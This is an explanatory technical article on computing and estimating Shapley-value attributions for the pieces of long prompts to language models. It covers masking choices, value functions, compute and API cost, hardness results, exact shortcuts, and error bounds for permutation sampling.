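# Estimating Shapley Values over Long Texts by Hierarchical Sampling

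## Shapley values for pieces of a text

A Shapley value is one party's share of a result that several parties produced together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure what taking part in a game is worth to each player. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain predictions, often under the name SHAP, by treating the features of an input as the players and the prediction as the result to divide. With a language model, each piece of the prompt gets a number that measures how much it moved the model towards its output. Someone who gives a model a forty-page lease and gets a one-line answer can use these numbers to look for the clauses that most influenced the answer.

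Hierarchical sampling estimates Shapley values for the pieces of a long text. A piece's exact value is an average over all the orders in which the pieces could be added to the prompt, and a long text has too many orders to try them all. Sampling uses only some of the orders, drawn at random. Hierarchical sampling also starts with large pieces, such as sentences or passages, and splits only those that turn out to matter. Before estimating the values, one has to decide what counts as a piece, what it means for a piece to be missing, and which number to divide among the pieces.

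### Players, coalitions and a game with three clues

A *player* is a unit of the input that receives a score. It can be a token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one symbol), a sentence or a whole document. A *coalition* is the set of players that remain in the input for one run of the model, and each run is a *model call*. The *value function* v turns the model's output on a coalition S into a number, v(S). If N is the set of all n players, v(N) is the value for the full text and v(∅) is the value with every player removed. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is the change in v when i is added, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

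Some parts of the prompt can stay in every coalition and receive no score. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It scores the question's tokens and the image's patches, but keeps the answer instruction and chat formatting fixed. For question answering over a passage, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question fixed and scores only the passage. The "empty" coalition is then the question without the passage, and the model still produces a reply. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) makes the same point about a completely empty prompt, which is still a valid input. So v(∅) is rarely zero, and the scores add up to the value of the full prompt minus v(∅).

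Suppose a prompt contains three clues, a, b and c, and the model names the right culprit whenever it has at least two of them. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers correctly when given the set of clues S, and 0 otherwise. The amount that clue a adds to v depends on which clues are already in the prompt. It adds 0 to an empty prompt, 1 to a prompt that holds only b, and 0 to a prompt that holds both b and c. The Shapley value of a is the average amount it adds when the clues are put in one at a time, taken over every possible order. Each order is a *permutation*, and three clues have six.

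| Order of entry | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The order is only the order in which the clues join the coalition. The clues keep their positions in the text, so the model receives the same text whether a or b joined first.

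The clue that enters second changes the outcome, and each clue is second in two of the six orders. This is equivalent to a majority vote among three voters. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, describe voters who declare their votes one after another. If all orders are equally likely, a voter's Shapley value is the probability of deciding the outcome.

A method that takes less computation is to remove each player from the full text once and measure the change. In the three-clue game, this *leave-one-out* score is zero for every clue because the other two always suffice, so the clues together get no credit for an answer that depends on them. Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Naudot and colleagues describe a game in which two features achieve 1 together and 0 apart. Removing either one loses the full 1, so the scores add up to 2 when there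 is only 1 to share. The three-clue failure is the greater concern for long documents because they tend to repeat information.

### Two formulas for the same average

Write P(π, i) for the set of players that come before i in the permutation π. The Shapley value of player i, φᵢ, is then

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(P(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π, i)) ], summed over all n! permutations π.

Many papers print a sum over coalitions instead:

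φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that leave out i.

The two formulas agree because many permutations repeat the same comparison. For a given coalition S, the members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. All of these permutations contribute the same difference, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so multiplying the two counts and dividing by n! gives the weight in the second formula. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, describes this weight as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

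With three players, the weights are 2/6 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 2/6 for the pair. Clue a therefore gets 2/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 1 + 2/6 · 0 = 1/3, as in the table. Narahari applies the same weights to a game in which a coalition earns 300 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and nothing otherwise. Player 1's share is 200, and the other two get 50 each. In a prompt, player 1 would be the one fact the answer needs, and the other two would be interchangeable supporting details.

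The averaging may look arbitrary, but there is a theorem behind it. Narahari proves that only one way of scoring players satisfies all of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, every score is the same weighted sum of the scores under each.

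Narahari combines efficiency and the null player into a single "carrier" axiom with the same content. Efficiency is visible in the table, where every row adds up to 1. Along any one order, each intermediate v appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the differences add up to v(N) − v(∅). Naudot and colleagues set linearity aside as having no role in their work, but it is useful for answers of more than one token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare their method with PartitionSHAP, a tool that scores the input separately for each output token. They add up its scores over the output tokens, and by linearity the totals are the scores for the summed log-probability of the whole answer.

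The theorem settles how to divide v. Whether v was worth dividing depends on two choices that the mathematics leaves open.

### Taking a player out

Removing a word from a sentence can change the meaning of the words that remain, whereas a committee member can stay at home and leave the other members intact. For example, if a random half of the words are removed from "The tenant may not sublet the flat without written consent", the result might be "The may sublet flat written", which hardly resembles anything a model learned from. Removing only "not" leaves a fluent sentence that gives the tenant the opposite right. In both cases, the model's output changes for reasons that have little to do with how it used the missing words in the original sentence.

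This kind of damage is common in the Shapley average. In a random order, a player is equally likely to enter at any position, so the coalition before it is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. About half of the comparisons averaged into a token's score therefore use a text missing more than half of its other tokens.

Deletion is the simplest way to remove a player, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it throughout. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for models that classify table rows written out as text, shows how deletion can go wrong when players are small. Deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", which gives a false age instead of omitting it. *TabSHAP* therefore treats the whole field, name and value together, as a single player and omits all of it. Larger players also help with prose, because a passage that has lost a whole sentence usually still consists of well-formed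 sentences.

Another option is to replace an absent player with something neutral. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each absent token with the pad token, the filler symbol that models use to even out the length of inputs. The usual reason for such replacements, given in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), is that deletion can push the input away from the kind of text the model knows, while a replacement at least keeps the length or the division into tokens stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every masking method has its weakness, but uses a dedicated mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. That seems too generous, because people also rarely write sentences with a mask symbol in the middle, and a model that wasn't trained on such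 gaps may well react to the symbol itself.

Replacing words with other real words keeps the text natural but changes what the score measures. Christoph Molnar's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example of swapping one place name for another. The score then measures the effect of the original place relative to the new one, whereas deletion would measure its effect relative to naming no place. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having BERT, a smaller language model, fill in masked words, but saw no measurable benefit over a fixed stand-in such as an empty string.

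Anyone running the model themselves can hide the absent tokens without changing the text, by setting their entries in the attention mask to zero. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared this method with five alternatives on 100 image questions. When the image is hidden, a model should answer as it does from the text alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those two answers, a measure of the gap between their probability distributions, was 0.37 for attention masking and 1.38 to 3.27 for the alternatives. Even so, when the questions were ranked by a bias score computed from the Shapley values, each alternative gave nearly the same ranking as attention masking, with rank correlations of at least 0.947.

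That is only mildly reassuring, because the rankings compare whole questions with one another and give little evidence about whether the tokens inside one question would keep their order. Three of the five alternatives also changed only how the image was removed and treated absent words exactly as attention masking does. For long texts, it is safer to follow *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, which advises comparing scores only when they share a removal method, since results depend on that method.

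### Turning the answer into a number

A language model returns text, and v has to return a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the functions that bridge the gap *scalarizers*. Their preferred one needs the model's probabilities. Run the model once on the full text and keep its answer, y, which has ℓ tokens. Then, for each coalition, measure how probable that same answer would have been:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, text with only S present), summed over t = 1 … ℓ.

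In Molnar's example, a model asked "Is this the Krusty Krab?" gives its most likely next token, "No", a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of about 36%. Explaining a six-token reply to this eight-token question one output token at a time would take 48 scores. Averaging over ℓ reduces this to eight scores and stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long.

The calculation takes little compute for a model call because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Software appends the fixed answer to the reduced prompt and reads the probabilities at every position from a single pass. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who use the same method with a different value function, put the overhead at a few percent at most for answers of 5 to 50 tokens when the input is much longer.

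The obstacle is limited access to log-probabilities. When Molnar wrote, GPT-5 and Claude gave users none, and GPT-4 and Gemini gave only those of the few most likely tokens. These may not be enough, because when a coalition lacks the crucial passage, the original answer can become so improbable that its tokens are no longer listed, and v matters most in those cases.

Without probabilities, the model has to write a new answer for every coalition, and v(S) becomes the similarity between that answer and the original. Naudot and colleagues turn both texts into vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this and four other measures:

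- BERTScore, which matches the two answers token by token
- BARTScore and a close relative, SUMM, which take the probability that a helper model would produce the original answer from the new one
- the odds, according to a model trained on logical inference, that one answer follows from the other.

In an example from their paper, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. A coalition without the birthplace yields "Not in the context" and a value of 0.01. A coalition that lacks only the end of the passage, about her rise to fame, yields the original answer and a value of 1.0. If "and raised" is removed as well, the model answers "She was born in Houston" and the value drops to 0.4, although this answers the question just as well. Because the value measures similarity to the original answer, the scores explain why the model gave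 that particular answer, including its wording, whether or not it is correct.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much the choice of scalarizer matters by ranking the same pieces of text under different scalarizers and correlating the rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Log-probability's rankings correlated with those of the text-only measures at 0.43 to 0.58 for a summarization model and 0.44 to 0.47 for a question-answering model. These correlations are modest, so a user who switches from log-probability to similarity should expect a noticeably different list of important passages. Some of the text-only measures agreed closely with each other, up to 0.95 for BARTScore and SUMM, which ran on the same helper model.

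They advise using log-probabilities wherever the model exposes them. When they deleted the top-scoring text and measured the effect with various scalarizers, the log-probability scores did well under all of them. BERTScore was the best substitute. But of 88 machine-learning practitioners who looked at both kinds of explanation, 57% thought the BERTScore version was more faithful to the model, and 35% thought the log-probability version was. People cannot see what happens inside a model, so their answers are evidence about which highlights look convincing, and the deletion test deserves more weight.

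A second language model can also act as judge and grade each new answer. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for sharing credit among the sources behind an AI search answer, reports that answers with much the same meaning can get different grades, which affects the Shapley values. *MaxShapley* instead has the judge break the original answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then computes the values from these ratings. This reduces the instability, but the values no longer show which sources the model used, since a source can support a point that the model took from somewhere else. Random decoding adds more noise because the same coalition can produce a different answer on every call.

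Enouen and colleagues address a different difficulty. A text generator, unlike a classifier, has too many possible answers to compute the probability of each, and decoding finds only a handful of them. They treat the tokens as voters who elect an answer, use probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and count only the increases that a token causes. They therefore need probabilities only for the answers that appear, and don't have to specify an answer in advance.

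With a different value function, Shapley values can explain something other than why a model gave its answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues want to know when a model ignores the picture, so their v(S) measures how far a coalition moves the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone. If the question is about a banana's colour and the picture shows a green banana, the words that pull the model towards "yellow" get high scores. In a variant for questions with a known solution, v(S) is based on the probability of the correct option, and a positive score marks a token that pulled the model away from that option. Both versions use the same players and formula, but a token can score positive in one and negative in the other.

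## What an exact computation costs

The table for the three-clue game has six rows, and each row passes through four coalitions, from the empty prompt to the full one. A program that called the model for every coalition in every row would make 24 calls. But the order in which clues are added doesn't affect the text, so there are only eight different coalitions. If the program stores v(S) for each coalition and reuses it, it needs only eight calls.

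A set of n players has n! permutations but only 2ⁿ coalitions, since each player is either in or out. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, count 2 · n! evaluations of v for one player under the permutation formula, and they recommend storing the results because so many permutations include the same coalitions. The coalition formula also repeats evaluations. Naudot and colleagues count about n · 2ⁿ evaluations if the program computes every comparison afresh for every player, and 2ⁿ if it stores the results. For 20 players, that is about 21 million evaluations without storage and about one million with it.

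| Players n | Permutations n! | Coalitions 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ calls at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.05 million | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 1.07 billion | 124 days |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 357,000 years |
| 1,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, which fits the table. Twenty players might be the sentences of a one-page letter or the tokens of a single sentence. Each additional player doubles the work, so a thousand times as many machines would allow only about ten more players.

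Someone who can only query the model, and knows nothing else about v, needs every one of these calls to compute an exact score. Every coalition has a weight above zero in the second formula, so if even one coalition's value is missing, the score could be anything. But the weights are tiny. With 50 players, a coalition of 25 has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the score of a player outside it. Sampling relies on this to approximate the score while leaving out most coalitions.

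Storing v(S) has a second benefit when the model's output is random. The efficiency axiom relies on the intermediate values cancelling out, which stored values always do. Naudot and colleagues prove that the values may not cancel if the program calls the model again each time, because the answers can differ. However, storing one random answer per coalition can make the model look more consistent than it is, because that answer stands for everything the model might have written. Averaging several answers per coalition represents the model better but multiplies the number of calls.

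### The work in one model call

A language model handles a request in two phases. During *prefill*, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. During *decoding*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each in its own pass. *Fairway* (Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to schedule such requests, gives prefill times of about 0.14 seconds for 1,000 tokens and 1.4 seconds for 10,000.

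The time grows faster than the length once texts become long enough. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), which describes a model for interpreting electrocardiograms, counts the arithmetic operations for reading T tokens as

2pT + 4LdT² + 2dV.

Here p is the number of parameters in the model's layers, L the number of layers, d the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model, and V the size of the vocabulary. The first term covers passing every token through the parameters. The second covers *attention*, the mechanism by which tokens use information from other tokens, and grows with the square of the text's length. The third covers predicting the next token and adds little to the total for a long text.

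For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, attention accounts by this formula for about 4% of the computation at 1,000 tokens, 27% at 10,000 and 79% at 100,000. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the computation for one call by about 35. A longer text therefore increases both the number of coalitions and the computation needed for each.

Writing an answer can take longer than reading the prompt. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Reading a prompt of 7,142 tokens took 158 milliseconds, and each decoding pass took 6.7 milliseconds. The processor spent almost all of each pass fetching the model's weights from memory, which it must do once per pass even to produce a single token.

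The choice of value function therefore affects how long each call takes. A similarity score requires a new answer for every coalition, and at the speeds above, writing 100 tokens adds about 0.66 seconds to the 0.16 seconds of reading. Log-probability requires no writing, so each call takes about a fifth as long.

At these timings, the table's rate of 100 calls a second would need eight H100s. With deletion, a coalition contains half the tokens on average, so reading one from a 7,142-token text would take roughly 80 milliseconds, and one H100 could manage about 12 calls a second. Running many coalitions together helps mostly with decoding, because they can share each fetch of the weights. Luo and colleagues measured 2.66 joules for a decoding pass that served one request and 9.15 joules for a pass that served 256. Prefill gains less because it is limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

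### Reusing the text before the change

Two coalitions that differ by one token produce nearly the same text, so processing the second from scratch seems wasteful. Software for running language models already avoids some of this waste with a *KV cache*. In each layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it uses in attention when processing later tokens. The software stores these vectors in the cache and reuses them for any opening tokens that a new prompt shares with the earlier one.

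The new prompt has to match from the first token. *Mirage* (2026), on the security of such caches, explains that this is because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Alikhani and colleagues give the example of a cache that holds some instructions followed by documents A, B and C. A prompt with the same instructions followed by A, B and D can reuse the instructions, A and B, but if the order is D, A, B, it can reuse only the instructions, even though A and B are both in the cache.

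When tokens are added one at a time in a random order, each new token takes its original place in the text, usually somewhere in the middle. The model can reuse its computation for the tokens before that place, but it must read the new token and everything after it. If the coalition has k tokens, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the k + 1 gaps, so on average k/2 tokens come before it and the model reads k/2 + 1 tokens instead of k + 1. Over a whole permutation of n tokens, the average total is n(n + 3)/4 tokens instead of n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1,000, that is 250,750 instead of 500,500.

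So the cache saves the model from processing about half the tokens. It saves only about a third of the attention work, because the tokens the model must still process come later and have more text before them. The model must also process any question placed after the text again each time.

Full enumeration can do better because the coalitions can be processed in any order. In dictionary order, each coalition extends an earlier one by a single token at the end, so the model processes only one new token of text per coalition. But it must still process the question and the answer separately for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

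Some systems also reuse the stored keys and values of text that follows a change. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) tested this on long-context benchmarks. Output quality was largely preserved for summaries and single-document questions, but reasoning across documents showed clear limitations. A more basic objection for Shapley values is that if the program removes a token but keeps the stored keys and values of the tokens after it, those still carry traces of the removed token. The player is then only partly absent, so the result is no longer v(S).

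### What the hardness theorems cover

If v follows a known rule, a cleverer algorithm might avoid going through all the coalitions. The classic reference on this question is *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994). Some later papers cite it for the claim that the Shapley value is NP-hard, and others for the claim that it is #P-hard. NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists when any proposed solution is easy to check, whereas #P problems involve counting such solutions.

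Deng and Papadimitriou prove that computing a voter's Shapley value in a weighted majority game is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in #P. In these games, each voter has a whole-number weight, and a coalition wins if it holds more than half the total. Their NP-hardness results concern other ways of judging a division, such as the core, the set of divisions that leave no coalition with less than it could earn by itself. #P-completeness is therefore the accurate result to cite for the Shapley value. It does imply NP-hardness, since counting a problem's solutions also shows whether it has any.

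A small example of the proof starts by counting the selections from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 that add up to 5, half of their total. There are two, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number then becomes the weight of a voter, and a fifth voter has weight 1. The total weight is 11, so a coalition needs 6 to win, and the fifth voter changes the outcome only by joining a coalition that has exactly 5. There are two such coalitions, each with two members and therefore a Shapley weight of 2! · 2!/5! = 1/30. The fifth voter's Shapley value is 2/30, and multiplying it by 30 gives the number of selections. A fast method for computing Shapley values would therefore give a fast method for this kind of counting, which most computer scientists believe does not exist.

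The same paper also gives an easy case. Suppose the players are cities, each pair of cities is joined by a highway with a known income, and a coalition earns the income of every highway between its members. A city's Shapley value is then half the total income of its highways, which takes only a few additions to compute. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes exact Shapley values as "at least #P-hard", which is therefore true of the problem in general but not of every game.

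For machine-learning models, the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends heavily on how the value function treats absent features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) uses the model's average output when the absent features vary at random, and finds exact values intractable even for logistic regression with independent features. That average is itself hard to compute, so the result doesn't settle whether replacing absent features with a fixed value, such as a pad token, would make the problem easier.

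*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan et al., 2025) also studies fixed replacements. For decision trees and linear regression, it gives polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For neural networks with sigmoid units, it proves that no such algorithm exists unless P = co-NP, which most researchers think is false. The proof again uses weighted voting, constructing a network that imitates a voting game so that the Shapley value shows whether a given voter can ever change the outcome.

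Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied which feature of a network makes exact computation hard. For binarized networks, a simplified kind, the problem becomes tractable if the width of the layers is fixed, but fixing only the depth leaves it hard. None of these theorems is about transformers, the usual architecture of language models. But transformers contain feed-forward networks with layers thousands of units wide, so there is little reason to expect exact computation to be easier for them.

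Hardness theorems describe the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's weights to prove upper and lower bounds on v for whole groups of coalitions, then splits the groups until the bounds meet. The method found exact values for a small image classifier in 34 seconds on an image cut into 64 patches, despite the 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because the output was constant across many of them. On tabular data, it was exact for up to 25 features, while ordinary enumeration ran out of GPU memory beyond 20. It failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. These networks are far smaller than a language model, and the method needs the weights, so for long texts it is mainly evidence that a large number of coalitions doesn't always rule out an exact answer.

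### Games with an exact shortcut

Enumeration is practical when there are few enough players. Luo and colleagues wanted to divide a GPU's energy use among the requests it serves together. The players are the requests, and v(S) is the energy needed to serve only the requests in S. The empty coalition uses no energy, so measuring every other coalition takes 255 runs for eight requests and would take 4.3 billion for 32.

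A program can also split a long text into small games by taking a few neighbouring players at a time. Naudot and colleagues slide a window of w players along the input, compute exact Shapley values inside it while keeping everything outside in the prompt, and average each player's scores over the windows that contain it. For 1,000 players and a window of three, this takes fewer than 8,000 calls. But the averages need not equal the Shapley values of the full game. In the three-clue game, a window of two gives each clue 1/2, so the scores add up to 3/2 instead of 1. If a document states the same fact twice, further apart than the window's length, each statement can get zero because the other is always present, as also happens with leave-one-out.

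For larger groups of requests, Luo and colleagues found a formula for each request's Shapley value. Each pass of the model uses a fixed amount of energy, mostly to fetch the weights, plus a separate amount for each request. In any order, the first request to join a pass adds the whole fixed amount, and the others add none of it. Each of m requests is equally likely to be first, so its share is 1/m of the fixed amount plus its own part. Because Shapley values are linear, a request's total is the sum of its shares over all passes. Luo and colleagues checked the formula against Shapley values from actual GPU runs, computed exactly for eight requests and estimated by sampling for more. For batches of 8 to 256 requests that start together, the formula's total error was 0.4% to 4.3%, compared with 13.4% to 61.3% for splitting the energy by token counts.

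The formula needs a correction when requests arrive at different times, because removing one request then changes which of the others run together. Words in a prompt are more like these requests, since removing one word can change what the others contribute.

Another shortcut applies when only the best player counts. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, train models to offer several suggestions at once, such as places to visit, and reward the whole set according to its best member. Suppose three suggestions have ratings of 5, 4 and 3. All three could supply the first 3 points, so each gets 1. Only the top two could supply the next point, so each gets another 1/2. The last point goes to the best suggestion alone. The Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. In general, with the K ratings in descending order and R₍K+1₎ = 0, the suggestion in place j gets

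φⱼ = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₊₁)/k, summed over k = j … K.

Computing all the values this way takes on the order of K² arithmetic operations and no further model calls.

*MaxShapley* applies the same idea to its support scores for sources. For each key point in the answer, a set of sources is worth the score of its best source, and v(S) is a weighted sum over the key points. Because Shapley values are linear, the program can compute them separately for each key point and then take the weighted sum. For each key point, sorting m sources by their support and passing through the list once takes on the order of m log m operations. With five key points and ten sources, a judge model has to provide 50 support scores, whereas full enumeration would require writing and grading a new answer for each of 1,024 coalitions.

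On one set of multi-step questions, the method used 5.4% of the tokens that full enumeration needed, and the sources it chose as relevant overlapped with human labels at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Its rank correlation with the fully enumerated Shapley values was only somewhat above 0.5. The method is therefore better at finding relevant sources than at reproducing their Shapley values, as one would expect when the value function is different.

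An ordinary prompt fits none of these forms. In the three-clue game, each clue alone is worth 0, so a rule that counts only the best clue would value every pair at 0, when each pair is actually worth 1. Treating the clues as cities joined by highways also fails, because each of the three pairs would have to be worth 1, making the full prompt worth 3. Longer texts can have more complicated dependencies. In a lease, the answer to a question about subletting could depend on a definition of "the Premises" on page 2, a ban on subletting on page 19 and an exception on page 31. Nothing in a language model limits how many passages can interact this way.

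One can always use a simpler value function, but the scores then explain that function instead of the model's output. A binary hierarchy of spans also requires a polynomial amount of computation, but it leaves the original value function v unchanged and restricts the orders in which players may enter.

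## Estimating by sampled permutations of single tokens

Averaging over some of the n! orders instead of all of them gives an estimate of the Shapley values at a cost the user can choose. *Flat sampling* does this with every token as a separate player:

1. Draw a random order of the n tokens, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the tokens one at a time in that order, calling the model after each addition.
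3. Record how much v changed when each token joined.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for T orders, then average the T changes recorded for each token.

One run through the first three steps is a *pass*. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of sampling permutations to Mann and Shapley's 1960 study of electoral-college voting. According to the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), Castro, Gómez and Tejada were the first to propose it for cooperative games in general, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009).

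In the three-clue game, each clue's estimate is the share of passes in which it comes second. Suppose the first two orders are b, a, c and c, a, b. The estimate is then 1 for a and 0 for b and c. The true values are 1/3 each, and the estimates approach them with more passes.

The estimate is nevertheless *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value is φᵢ. The expected change in one randomly drawn order is φᵢ, because φᵢ is the average change over all orders. The average of T such changes has the same expected value.

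The scores from each pass add up to v(N) − v(∅), as in each row of the three-clue table, as long as the program reuses each coalition's value in both comparisons that involve it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this reuse also halves the number of model calls. The empty and full prompts are the same in every pass, so the program can call the model once on each and keep the results. It then makes T(n − 1) + 2 calls in total, or about T·n.

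### The price of a hundred passes

If absent tokens are deleted and nothing is cached, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 tokens of the text in one pass, or about T·n²/2 in T passes. Replacing absent tokens with pad tokens keeps every prompt at full length, which doubles the total to about T·n².

Anthropic's *Pricing* for 1 December 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, at $8 per million input tokens, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For T = 100, the input alone costs:

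| | 1,000-token text | 100,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Input tokens | 50 million | 500 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $400 | $4 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, batch rate | $200 | $2 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5 | $50,000 |

The batch rate is a 50% discount for requests that can wait. The text in the second column is a hundred times longer and the bill is ten thousand times higher, even though Fable 5.2 has no surcharge for long prompts.

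A similarity score requires written answers, which cost extra. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, 100-token answers would add $400 for the short text, doubling its bill, and $40,000 for the long one, raising its bill by only 1%.

Prompt caching saves less money than the low price of cache reads suggests. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from Fable 5.2's cache but $10 to write to it. On average, half of the coalition comes before the newly added token. Even if the service could reuse all of that half, the program would have to write the other half to the cache again, so the average price would be $5.10 per million tokens, a saving of 36%.

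Running the model oneself avoids the bill but is slow. At the 12 calls a second estimated above for a 7,142-token text on one H100, 100 passes would take more than 16 hours. Enouen and colleagues also found that flat sampling took hours with T5, an openly available language model.

### How the error shrinks

Let X be the change recorded for one token in one pass. It has mean φᵢ and some variance σ², which measures how much the token's effect depends on what is already in the prompt. The passes are independent, so the sum of T changes has variance Tσ² and their average has variance σ²/T. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of this:

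standard error = σ/√T.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. In the three-clue game, X is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so σ = √(1/3 · 2/3) ≈ 0.47. The standard error is 0.047 after 100 passes and 0.024 after 400.

An error of 0.047 is tolerable for a score of 1/3, but scores in a long text can be far smaller. In an artificial example, a text has 1,000 tokens and the model answers correctly as soon as more than half of them are present. One token in each order changes the answer from wrong to correct, and every token has a Shapley value of 0.001. After 100 passes, at least 900 tokens have an estimated score of zero, although all 1,000 are equally important. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the Shapley value would take about 100,000 passes.

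Estimating σ from the recorded changes, the usual way to report uncertainty, also fails in this example. A token has a 90% chance of never changing the answer in 100 passes. When that happens, its recorded changes are all zero, and so is its estimated standard error. Scores in real texts are less even, and a few tokens often have much larger ones. But a zero from flat sampling can still mean that none of the sampled permutations put the token at a point where it would change the answer.

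### A guarantee, and why it asks for so much

A standard error gives the typical size of the error, but someone who has to defend a score may want a bound on the chance of a large error. Castro, Gómez and Tejada derived such a bound from the central limit theorem, which states that the distribution of the average of many independent draws approaches a bell curve. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that the theorem is exact only as the number of draws goes to infinity. For a finite number of draws from an unknown distribution, nobody can say how far off the bound is.

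They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any number of passes. It requires only the range R, the difference between the largest and smallest change that a token can cause:

P(|estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Tε²/R²).

This covers one token. To cover all n at once, allow each token a failure probability of δ/n, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) combines the two steps in this way. Setting the right-hand side to δ/n and solving for T gives

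T ≥ (R²/2ε²) · ln(2n/δ).

If v lies between 0 and 1, a token can change it by anything from −1 to 1, so R = 2. For an error of at most ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and the first factor is 4/0.005 = 800. With 1,000 players, the logarithm is about 10.6 and T is about 8,500 permutations. With 10 players, the logarithm is about 6.0 and T is about 4,800. The number of players has little effect on the number of permutations but a large effect on the cost of each one. For the 1,000-token text, 8,500 permutations would require processing 4.2 billion tokens, which would cost $34,000 at Fable 5.2's standard rate.

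For ten players, the bound is too high to be useful. Sampling that many permutations would take about 43,000 model calls if results were not stored, whereas calling the model once on each of the 1,024 coalitions gives the exact answer.

The bound is pessimistic mainly because it uses only the range. It has to hold for a token that raises v by 1 in half of the orders and lowers it by 1 in the other half, but most tokens in a text usually change v very little. If σ is 0.1 for every token and the averages follow a bell curve, about 66 passes give the same accuracy for all 1,000 tokens. Adding up the failure probabilities also loosens the bound, because it treats the failures as if no two ever happened together. If adding a token never lowers v, R is 1 instead of 2 and the bound falls to about 2,100.

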